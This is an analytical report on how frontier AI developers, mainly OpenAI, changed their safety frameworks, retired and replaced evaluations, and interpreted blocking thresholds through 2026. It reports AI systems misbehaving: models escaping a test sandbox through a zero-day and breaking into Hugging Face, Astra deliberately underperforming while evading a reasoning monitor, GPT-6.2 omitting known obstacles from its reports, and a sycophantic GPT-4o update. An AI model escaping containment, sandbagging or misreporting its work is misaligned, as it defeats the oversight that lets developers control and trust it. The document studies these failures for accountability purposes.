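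Oren Etzioni, who founded a nonprofit that helps people detect AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, said OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" for children, for people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Mowshowitz focused on the highest level of the old scale, "critical" persuasion, which OpenAI defined in 2023 as the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. He doubts that society could cope with a model like that, but accepts that other teams and institutions can handle the milder risks.

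Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher whom press coverage often puts among the critics, objected in print to a different change: OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning versions given extra training. In 2023 the company had promised to test versions fine-tuned for each particular kind of misuse, to see the worst that an attacker might achieve. Version 2 of its framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what OpenAI should do if it is going to release a model's weights, the files that would let anyone run and retrain the model. Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI had never kept the 2023 promise. Adler's point may matter more than it seems to, because weaker testing makes it easier to miss a danger in the categories that remain.

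The timing also drew suspicion. Axios reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" on persuasion. By the 2023 definitions, a "medium" model is about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. OpenAI had described such a model as a significant help to scammers. The next level, "high", would have blocked release. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be "a troubling trend" if companies deprioritized risks just as their systems approached them.

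This concern is fair, but there is little evidence that OpenAI was avoiding a bad result. A "high" model would have had to match a "country-wide change agent", which is far more persuasive than a newspaper opinion piece, and the "medium" rating doesn't show that any model was close to "high". OpenAI's models were nearing a blocking level in biology that spring, but it kept that category. The reasons it gave for dropping persuasion would also have applied if its models had scored "low".

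The new measures might protect people as well as the old rule did against an influence campaign run by a hostile government. Such a campaign takes time and leaves traces in OpenAI's own records, and the company can close the accounts. Investigators may also learn more from real misuse than from a laboratory test of whether an essay changes minds. But these measures mostly work after release, and they depend on somebody breaking a rule. They are poorly suited to a model that persuades its own users in ordinary conversation, where there may be no rule-breaker to find. OpenAI also can't use them to find out how persuasive a new model is before millions of people start talking to it.

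OpenAI could have filled part of that gap with little effort by making persuasion a Research Category or by continuing to publish a persuasion score with each release. Outsiders could then have watched for a rise from "medium" to "high", even though no score would have blocked a release. The decision is easier to defend for the models of early 2025 than for much more persuasive ones, and by dropping the ratings OpenAI made it harder to notice when models become that persuasive.

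### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic did

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published frameworks. These frameworks don't all cover the same hazards, and Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI on persuasion.

On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for "harmful manipulation" (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The company must then review a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk far enough, before releasing the model externally, so the manipulation tests can block a release.

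Google DeepMind had no better science to rely on than OpenAI did. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in the version published that September, calls research on severe manipulation "nascent" and the threshold "exploratory", and warns that the threshold may change substantially. It also agrees with part of OpenAI's likely reasoning, that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. But it uses these points to argue against very costly security for such models, while OpenAI may have treated similar facts as grounds for leaving the hazard out.

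The company has since worked on the measurement problem. When the threshold came out, a representative told Axios that the company had built new manipulation tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) described its method in March 2026. Researchers record people's attitudes, randomly assign them either to a comparison group without AI or to a model with explicit or non-explicit instructions to steer them, and then measure their beliefs and behavior. They aim to learn both how well a model manipulates people and how inclined it is to try. A change of attitude in a study is very different from severe harm in the world, so these tests only partly answer the objection that persuasion is hard to measure. But they show that a developer can run a reasonably careful experiment before a release.

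Google's manipulation threshold is still in force. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April 2026, keeps the threshold and raises the security it recommends for models that reach it, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, confirmed in late September that this was the newest version. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes a separate assessment of the model against the threshold, along with outside testing. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also has a section on harmful manipulation.

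Google DeepMind has been less consistent about other hazards. It kept nuclear and radiological threats in the same category as biological and chemical ones, so they can still block a release. The first version of its framework included autonomy as a domain (Google DeepMind, 2024), but by November 2025 Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) no longer listed it among the four main domains. The company was then treating the risk of a model acting against its operators as exploratory, with no explicit criteria for when that risk was acceptable. In April 2026 it brought part of this hazard back by adding a threshold for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that it can't rule out their seriously undermining human control. A model that reaches this threshold needs an assessment of the remaining risk before any outside release. So a hazard removed from the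 tests that can block a release can be restored, at least when the developer keeps working on it.

Anthropic had reclassified autonomous replication six months before OpenAI did. Under its original 2023 policy, a model that showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own would have needed stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced that threshold with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities. When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic has to test it further and speed up its preparation of stronger protections, but the model doesn't automatically need stricter safeguards. Anthropic also set separate thresholds for the ability to automate AI research, much as OpenAI later separated self-improvement from the rest of autonomy. The checkpoint was weaker than the rule it replaced, but it still required Anthropic to act when a model reached a stated level. OpenAI's Research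 Category has no such requirement.

In the same revision, Anthropic put cyber operations on a list of capabilities that needed more investigation, with no threshold and no required safeguards. It argued that stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because the same skills could help defenders. It also left itself free to test for cyber capabilities before or after a release. Anthropic has since replaced this policy with the 2026 rewrite that Karnofsky led.

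OpenAI kept cybersecurity as a Tracked Category throughout, and that category led to the pause in work on Astra in August 2026, less than two years after Anthropic had judged it too early to set a threshold for cyber operations. OpenAI's categories from April 2025 still applied when it released Astra in September 2026, although it is now rewriting the framework.

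## Retiring old tests and adding new ones

OpenAI has kept biology and cybersecurity in its framework since 2023, but it has replaced many of its tests for them. Dropping a hazard's tests can reduce protection as much as dropping the hazard from the framework. It also attracts less attention, because the change usually appears in a system card rather than a new version of the framework.

Developers most often retire a test because it is saturated. Depending on the test, a high score can be good or bad news for safety.

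### When a high score is good news

A high score on a robustness test means the model resisted attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the model in a web page or document. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them. OpenAI announced the change in one sentence and did not say whether a bad score on either test could have blocked a release.

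OpenAI now tests for prompt injection with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. Astra withstood 99.79% of GPT-Red's attacks hidden in outside content, up from 96.23%. It also withstood 99.99% of user attempts to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI already calls the second result saturated, so that test may soon need replacing too.

A test that every model passes rarely affects a decision, so a developer loses little by dropping it except the chance to notice if a later model gets worse. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case like this from before the model's November release. SecureBio asked several versions of the model for help with evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests even with OpenAI's outside filters switched off, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. After SecureBio reported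 this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably never at risk. But if SecureBio had dropped the test because the previous model refused, nobody might have noticed that the new model had lost this layer of protection.

A near-perfect score can also be less reassuring than it looks. If an attack works 0.21% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. And a model may do well on a fixed set of attacks because its developer trained it on similar ones. OpenAI partly guards against this by taking half the prompts in its jailbreak tests from an attacker it didn't use to generate training data.

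### When a high score is bad news

A high score on a test of dangerous capability means the model may be able to do harm. Once models exceed the test's indicative threshold, the test can no longer rule out that danger. If the developer then retires the test without replacing it, the next model will look safer even if it is more capable.

As with the saturated chemistry exam in the earlier example, the developer needs a harder test that would give different scores to a merely capable model and a very dangerous one, or it should keep treating its models as dangerous. OpenAI did both when it retired its saturated tests for High ability in cybersecurity, replacing them with harder ones and rating Astra Critical. By November, the cybersecurity chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had a heading for Critical-level tests but none for High, which seems reasonable for models already past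 High.

The harder tests may not stay useful for long either. In one of them, ExploitBench, a model has to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated because Astra was trained on some of the old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024, and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff.

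### The replaced tests for Critical biology

OpenAI used to run three tests of biological design when deciding whether a model was Critical in biology. For Astra, it kept one, retired the tests on protein binding and DNA design, and added three new ones. It retired those two because of faults other than saturation; Astra scored far below both thresholds.

The protein-binding test was meant to hide from the model that exactly one of the five candidate proteins bound to the target. Some early versions of the model inferred this from a software setting whose name included "single_true". With that information, a model can score 20% by guessing, which is uncomfortably close to the 30% threshold. Astra scored 0.0%, although it is generally more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.6%. This drop suggests that the test was partly measuring something other than biology.

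In the DNA test, a second AI model called BPNet graded the designs by predicting how well they would bind. Nobody checked the predictions in a laboratory, so OpenAI worried that it would become hard to tell whether a model understood biology or had only learned to copy BPNet's mistakes.

These faults would be reasons to drop the tests whatever Astra scored. OpenAI also says it was working on replacements before it began testing Astra. It published the final scores, so readers can check that it wasn't hiding a bad result. Of the changes in these cases, this is among the closest to legitimate scoping.

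Astra stayed on the safe side of the threshold on all four of the current tests. Where OpenAI also tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse, the table gives the more capable of the two results:

| Test | What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging (kept) | How well variants of a virus used in gene therapy assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 protein function (new) | How single changes to a human protein affect its activity | 0.60 | 0.40 |
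| Coronavirus cell entry (new) | Which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution (new) | Which mutations will appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve | 9.40 (lower is more capable) | 12.58 |

The new tests fix the main fault of the DNA test. They use unpublished laboratory results, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and OpenAI can compare the model's predictions with what happened.

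The thresholds are less solid. OpenAI calls them preliminary, says they were difficult to set, and expects to change them. It chose all three new ones after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether 0.60 on the SHP2 test is stricter than 30% on the old protein-binding test. OpenAI rightly compared the old and new tests by running both on the same model, Astra. But Astra was on the safe side of every threshold, so the comparison doesn't show which set of thresholds a model would cross first.

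The new tests also measure the danger only indirectly. The phage test involves viruses that infect bacteria, and the coronavirus test uses natural proteins on viruses that can't reproduce. OpenAI acknowledges this, and it probably couldn't test the danger much more directly without doing dangerous experiments.

All four tests are about design, but an expert who wanted to build a new pathogen would face other obstacles, such as coming up with the idea and doing the laboratory work. OpenAI has started to test for these. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several exploratory tests, including one in which the model carries out weeks of simulated laboratory work without help. OpenAI reports the results of that test but has no indicative threshold for it yet. The test will be able to block a release only if OpenAI decides what score would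 be concerning.

In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI makes this status easier to see by putting the tests it uses to assess each capability level under one heading and "additional informational assessments" under another.

### Two more biology tests that may go

OpenAI has a harder decision about its four tests for High ability in biology. Astra scored above the threshold on three, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of those because they may be saturated.

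One is the 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge. Astra got 38 questions right, declined about 16 and got about six wrong, so it exceeds the 80% threshold only if refusals count as correct. More than a quarter of its responses are now refusals, which is a decent reason to replace the test. But OpenAI could first give the questions to the version of Astra that doesn't refuse, as it already does for several of the Critical tests.

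The other is TroubleshootingBench, in which the model finds errors in unpublished laboratory protocols. Astra's 48.44% is above the threshold of 36.4%, but this is an unusual kind of saturation, because Astra got more than a third of the questions wrong even with refusals counted as correct. Some of the questions it got wrong may be faulty, in which case the highest realistic score is well below 100%. If not, the test can still be used to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and only the threshold has stopped being useful.

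If OpenAI retired both tests and added none, it would have two left. Astra is above the threshold on the virology test and below it on the test of errors in published protocols, so it would go from being above the threshold on three of four tests to one of two.

There is no published counting rule, so the Safety Advisory Group could require either one test or a majority of tests for a High rating. Astra would keep its High rating under the first rule and lose it under the second, even though Astra itself had not changed.

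OpenAI might retire the virology test next. SecureBio ran its own version on Astra, which scored 57.8%, the highest score SecureBio had seen. If OpenAI retired that test too, the only remaining test would be the one on which Astra scores below the threshold. A developer that retires each capability test once its models exceed the threshold will always be left with tests on which they score below it, and its most capable model will look harmless.

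OpenAI hasn't behaved this way so far. It treated all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology. It did the same for GPT-6.2 in November, even though scores on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It also doesn't seem eager to drop TroubleshootingBench. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October for a life-sciences model, still list it, but have no heading for the hands-on knowledge test.

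The High rating now seems to rest more on OpenAI's habit of caution than on any score. OpenAI could make this safer by stating that its models stay High until stronger evidence shows otherwise. It has said that such evidence might come from laboratory studies that measure whether a model helps people do the work. A study like that would be a better guide than any of the four written tests, and if it found that novices got no meaningful help, lowering the rating would be legitimate.

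Low scores on a harder written test would be weaker evidence, because a model can do badly on purpose. OpenAI tested this by telling Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

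Astra did this on instruction, and the experiment doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. But the result is a reason to be careful about replacing a test that gave a worrying score with one that gave a reassuring score. A model can't easily fake a high score if it hasn't seen the answers, and the hands-on knowledge questions have never been published.

### Harder tests of AI research

OpenAI's tests for self-improvement are a more encouraging example. OpenAI had already introduced a new set with GPT-5.6 Sol because one older test, in which models changed OpenAI's own code, was becoming saturated, and another contained some problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions.

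The second fault would have made models look less capable than they were, since no model can score 100% on a test with impossible questions. Fixing it made the tests more likely to raise an alarm. A company that only wanted to release models faster would have had little reason to fix it.

One of the new tests uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%) and was still below OpenAI's threshold for High. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement, making it OpenAI's first publicly released model with that rating. So replacing the tests did not stop OpenAI from finding that a model had reached the High threshold.

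However, outsiders can't repeat most of this work because the bugs and their solutions come from OpenAI's private research. As models outgrow public tests, a developer may have few other sources of realistic and unfamiliar problems, but the public then has to take more on trust.

### How a flattering chatbot led to new blocking tests

OpenAI has also given some tests more power to block releases, usually after something went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

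OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this got through. The company had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks this change and others, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

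None of OpenAI's tests before launch measured sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a release.

Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but the automated tests looked fine and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI relied on the quantitative results rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

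OpenAI then promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would act on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. The framework it had published the month before takes almost the opposite approach, requiring a hazard to be measurable, among other things, before OpenAI will track it. The standards differ partly because the stakes are different. Delaying a chatbot update by a week does little harm, so OpenAI can act on weaker evidence.

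OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. In the GPT-5 system card, it reported significant progress in reducing sycophancy. The promise has since become harder to track. The model behaviour chapters of the Astra system card have headings for hallucinations and for deceiving users, but none for sycophancy. OpenAI may still run a sycophancy test before every launch, or may have merged that test into another, but outsiders cannot easily tell.

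GPT-6.2 raises a similar question about deception. According to the summary of OpenAI's findings that Mowshowitz reproduces, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI disclosed this and released the models. It may have kept its promise by weighing the problem and deciding it was tolerable. But without a stated level of deception that would block a launch, almost any decision is compatible with the promise.

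### Alignment tests before internal use

The blocking alignment evaluations that OpenAI introduced for Astra apply earlier, before wide use inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a previous failure that helps explain why OpenAI wanted them. An OpenAI model trained to work on long tasks was already in limited internal use when it began to misbehave in ways that existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It found that when models did better on these tests, they also behaved more safely in real use.

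The company tightened its controls again after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, during an evaluation in July 2026. For Astra, it added the blocking alignment evaluations and a period of restricted use before wider access.

Holding back internal use makes sense for this kind of danger. A model that acts against its operators can do damage as soon as it has access to their computers, so a test just before public release would come months too late. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how OpenAI also held back training, putting its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

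But tests built from past incidents may soon become less informative. Once OpenAI has used a failure to improve a model, the next model will probably pass the test for that failure, even if it is no safer in general. After publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a note identifying which alignment tests it had built after training, and warned that an absence of failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable everywhere. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor.

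### Blocking tests outside the framework

A company can let this kind of test lapse much more easily than one its framework requires. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, readers could see the deletion in the new version. But OpenAI made its promise about behaviour problems in a blog post and announced the blocking alignment evaluations in a system card. Neither kind of document gets a new version in which readers would notice a missing commitment.

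OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for Astra even inside the company, because of its ability to hack and to act on its own. OpenAI introduced the alignment evaluations as part of those safeguards, but the framework's text dates from April 2025 and doesn't mention them. OpenAI could therefore replace them with something else it considers sufficient without changing the framework. In its account of Astra's internal use, OpenAI also doesn't name the tests or say what result would count as a failure, so it could weaken them and still describe them the same way.

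There is no sign that OpenAI has dropped its alignment tests. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, alignment testing is still a step in internal deployment. There are also good reasons to keep some details of tests private, since a model could learn to pass a test whose contents are public. A company that had to amend its framework before adding any test might also add fewer tests, or add them more slowly after an incident.

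A company could still publish a list of its blocking tests with each release. It could give each test's name, the hazard it covers and the date it was added, and explain why any tests had been removed since the previous model. OpenAI already does most of this for its biology tests, and it could do the same for sycophancy without revealing any of the questions.

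## Disputes over whether a blocking condition was met

A rule can also block less than readers expected because of how a company interprets it, even if its text stays the same. OpenAI had a dispute of this kind in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and a larger one that summer over what counts as Critical.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and long-range autonomy

OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026. It would consider the rating only if a model had strong results on all three of its tests. The model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, and scored 90% on a test of consistency, up from 87%. OpenAI wasn't sure the model had reached High but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution.

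The rating brought in a set of safeguards. The 2025 framework has a table with one column for the risks at each threshold and another for the safeguards. For High cybersecurity, OpenAI describes two risks:

- Attackers could use the model to automate cyberattacks and carry out many more of them.
- "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get past OpenAI's sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

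The safeguards column has four entries:

- security controls that meet the High standard
- High-standard safeguards against misuse, for external deployment
- High-standard safeguards against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment
- work on better policies and tools for cyberdefense

Misalignment here means a model acting against its developers' intentions. The entry on misalignment has no condition about autonomy, and OpenAI doesn't mark which safeguard belongs to which risk.

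The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, read the safeguards column literally. It argued that OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards because GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cybersecurity, and said the company didn't appear to have them. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. Nolan (2026) reported both positions in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The stakes were higher than in earlier disputes because, since January, California law had required large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

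OpenAI accepted that its wording was "ambiguous". It said in a note in the system card that it had recently noticed the problem and would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

### How well each reading fits the text

OpenAI's reading fits the risk column well. The framework calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and a model that can't work alone for long is unlikely to escape from a sandbox and sabotage research. If the danger arises only when a model is also autonomous, safeguards against it do little for a model that lacks autonomy.

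The Research Categories entry for long-range autonomy gives OpenAI some further support. It lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" for a model that is also High or Critical in any Tracked Category, which suggests that OpenAI had the combination of autonomy and High or Critical capability in mind. But if that combination already calls for a report in every category, it is hard to see why OpenAI wrote a separate misalignment requirement for cybersecurity and none for biology. OpenAI may have wanted a firm rule for cybersecurity, since the entry lists the report only as a potential response.

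The appendix is a bigger problem for OpenAI's reading. It lists claims OpenAI could make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with tests showing that the model can't carry out the harm by itself. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement. On OpenAI's reading, a High cybersecurity model faces the requirement only if it has autonomy. OpenAI couldn't make the claim about such a model, so the claim would have no use at that level.

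The Midas Project's reading fits OpenAI's wording better. OpenAI may still be describing honestly what it meant, because drafters often put a condition in one column and forget to repeat it in the next.

The two readings differ on the burden of proof. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have used the model widely inside the company if it had shown that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Under OpenAI's reading, it could go ahead as long as it had no evidence that the model was autonomous. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. A company with tests that weak could easily say it had seen no evidence of autonomy, even though it would struggle to prove that the model had none.

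OpenAI was more cautious about the cybersecurity rating than about autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out High ability, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards on either reading of the text.

The evidence about autonomy was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Two months earlier, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI had linked rising cyber ability to models that could operate for longer by themselves. However, the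 security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on multi-stage attack scenarios that required planning and recovery from errors, and the model solved none. In Irregular's other tests, it often gave up or asked for hints, against instructions.

OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding, because the model must complete the whole harmful sequence without human direction. Working for many hours on a problem an expert has set falls well short of that. OpenAI's conclusion was therefore plausible, and a spokesperson said its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed it. But outsiders couldn't check it, because there was no threshold to compare the model with.

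If the requirement did apply, OpenAI probably hadn't met it. It had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it reviewed a model's actions but couldn't stop them as they happened. OpenAI said this monitoring gave some reassurance that the model was rarely misaligned, but would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little covert behavior. But it found the model better at sabotaging AI research than any it had tested before, at least in short exercises where the model was told to do so. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do.

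The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The criticism is fair however one reads the table. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and a new version comes with a change log. OpenAI instead published this interpretation in the safety report for the model that benefited from it.

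### What a Critical rating required on paper

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about one safeguard at the High level. The framework's most drastic rule applies at the Critical level, and OpenAI has changed that rule since 2023.

OpenAI's 2023 rule banned further development of a model that still rated "critical" with its safeguards on. Under the 2025 rule, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

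The newer rule is stricter in one way, because the halt depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. Under the 2023 rule, good safeguards could have lowered the rating enough to avoid a halt. But OpenAI can now end the halt by writing an adequate specification, without bringing the model back below any set level. A separate passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, so OpenAI can't write a specification and then ignore it.

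The 2025 framework contains no Critical standard. Its appendix describes security practices and example safeguards only for High models. OpenAI explained that it had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. This was weaker than a promise, but it gave readers reason to expect that they would see the new rules before the company needed them.

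### The models that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were taking a cybersecurity test inside a sealed environment. They exploited a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers, to reach the open internet, and then broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models*, reported that several safety experts thought this met the definition of Critical, in which case OpenAI should already have halted development.

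A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two descriptions:

- It can find zero-days "of all severity levels" in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish when someone has given it only a high-level goal.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models would meet the threshold on a plain reading, since they had worked independently for a weekend and chained several zero-days together. But he thought the phrase "all severity levels" was open to dispute, because it might require a more serious exploit, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

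The break-in is weak evidence that the zero-day description was met, because it involved only a few systems and the description requires many. It better fits the description of a novel attack, because the models found their own route out of one company's network and into another's, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Whether OpenAI's sandbox and Hugging Face's servers count as "hardened targets" is debatable because the framework doesn't define the term.

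OpenAI had also made the line between High and Critical less clear. In the framework, a High model automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* explained that High included models able to develop working zero-day exploits. After that, such an exploit alone could not show that a model was Critical, and the rating depended on vaguer criteria, such as how many systems the model could attack and how well they were defended.

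When Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, a spokesperson did not answer directly and said OpenAI was conducting a thorough review. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It gave no separate rating for the unreleased model. It later called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, which implies that the unreleased model had not received that rating.

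OpenAI may have been right that neither model met the full definition. But in February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule High out. By the same standard, it needed an argument for ruling out Critical after the break-in, and it didn't give one in its August posts. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network similarly said that if the incident didn't cross the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

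The incident also reopened the February dispute. Johnston argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy because they had reportedly acted alone for days, and he asked where the misalignment safeguards were. The incident doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous five months earlier, but it does show the weakness of waiting for evidence of autonomy without a good test for it, since the first evidence may come from an accident.

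Even under the Midas Project's reading, the safeguards might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI must have them for "large-scale internal deployment", and a test run may not count as deployment. OpenAI later explained that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, which it considered the riskiest uses, and had not monitored every model that was using tools. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports chief scientist Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products and concluded that they would have stopped the attack, but it had not used them in the original evaluation.

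### From a suspected Critical model to a release

Astra was a different model and took no part in the break-in. OpenAI evaluated it in early August and concluded within days that it might be Critical. The main events were:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Began pausing work after the break-in, including a two-week pause in some training |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
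| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned training run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

The two-week pause may not have been the halt that the framework calls for at Critical. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and covered certain training, including some of Astra's. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also pointed to the Critical finding. The incident and the finding probably both contributed to the slowdown, and outsiders can't fully separate their effects.

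The 7 August decision is more clearly an application of the framework. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of the new controls and began monitoring all uses of Astra with tool access. On 18 August it said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the secure environments first.

A partial pause is hard to reconcile with the literal meaning of "halt further development". OpenAI could argue that the stricter controls were the specification the rule required, so each piece of work could resume once it met them. Letting work resume this way is sensible, since researchers need to use a model to test its safeguards. But on 7 August, OpenAI was still putting many of the controls in place, and it didn't say that they amounted to a Critical standard. A stricter reading of the rule would require all development of Astra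 to stop until such a standard existed.

OpenAI could also have pointed out that it had not yet confirmed the rating. That defence would be weak because the framework also calls for extra safeguards during development when the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

When OpenAI did confirm the rating, it read the definition less strictly than it could have. Experts had watched Astra build an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a web page. In a separate test, the model combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control, which is close to the more serious kind of exploit that Johnston had thought the definition might require. On the newer version of ExploitBench, it also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted. OpenAI could still have argued that one browser and one operating system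 are not "many" critical systems.

The table below compares the rules with what happened:

| | Development of a Critical model | Release of a Critical model |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 text | Stops unless safeguards bring the rating down to "high" | Forbidden unless safeguards bring the rating down to "medium" |
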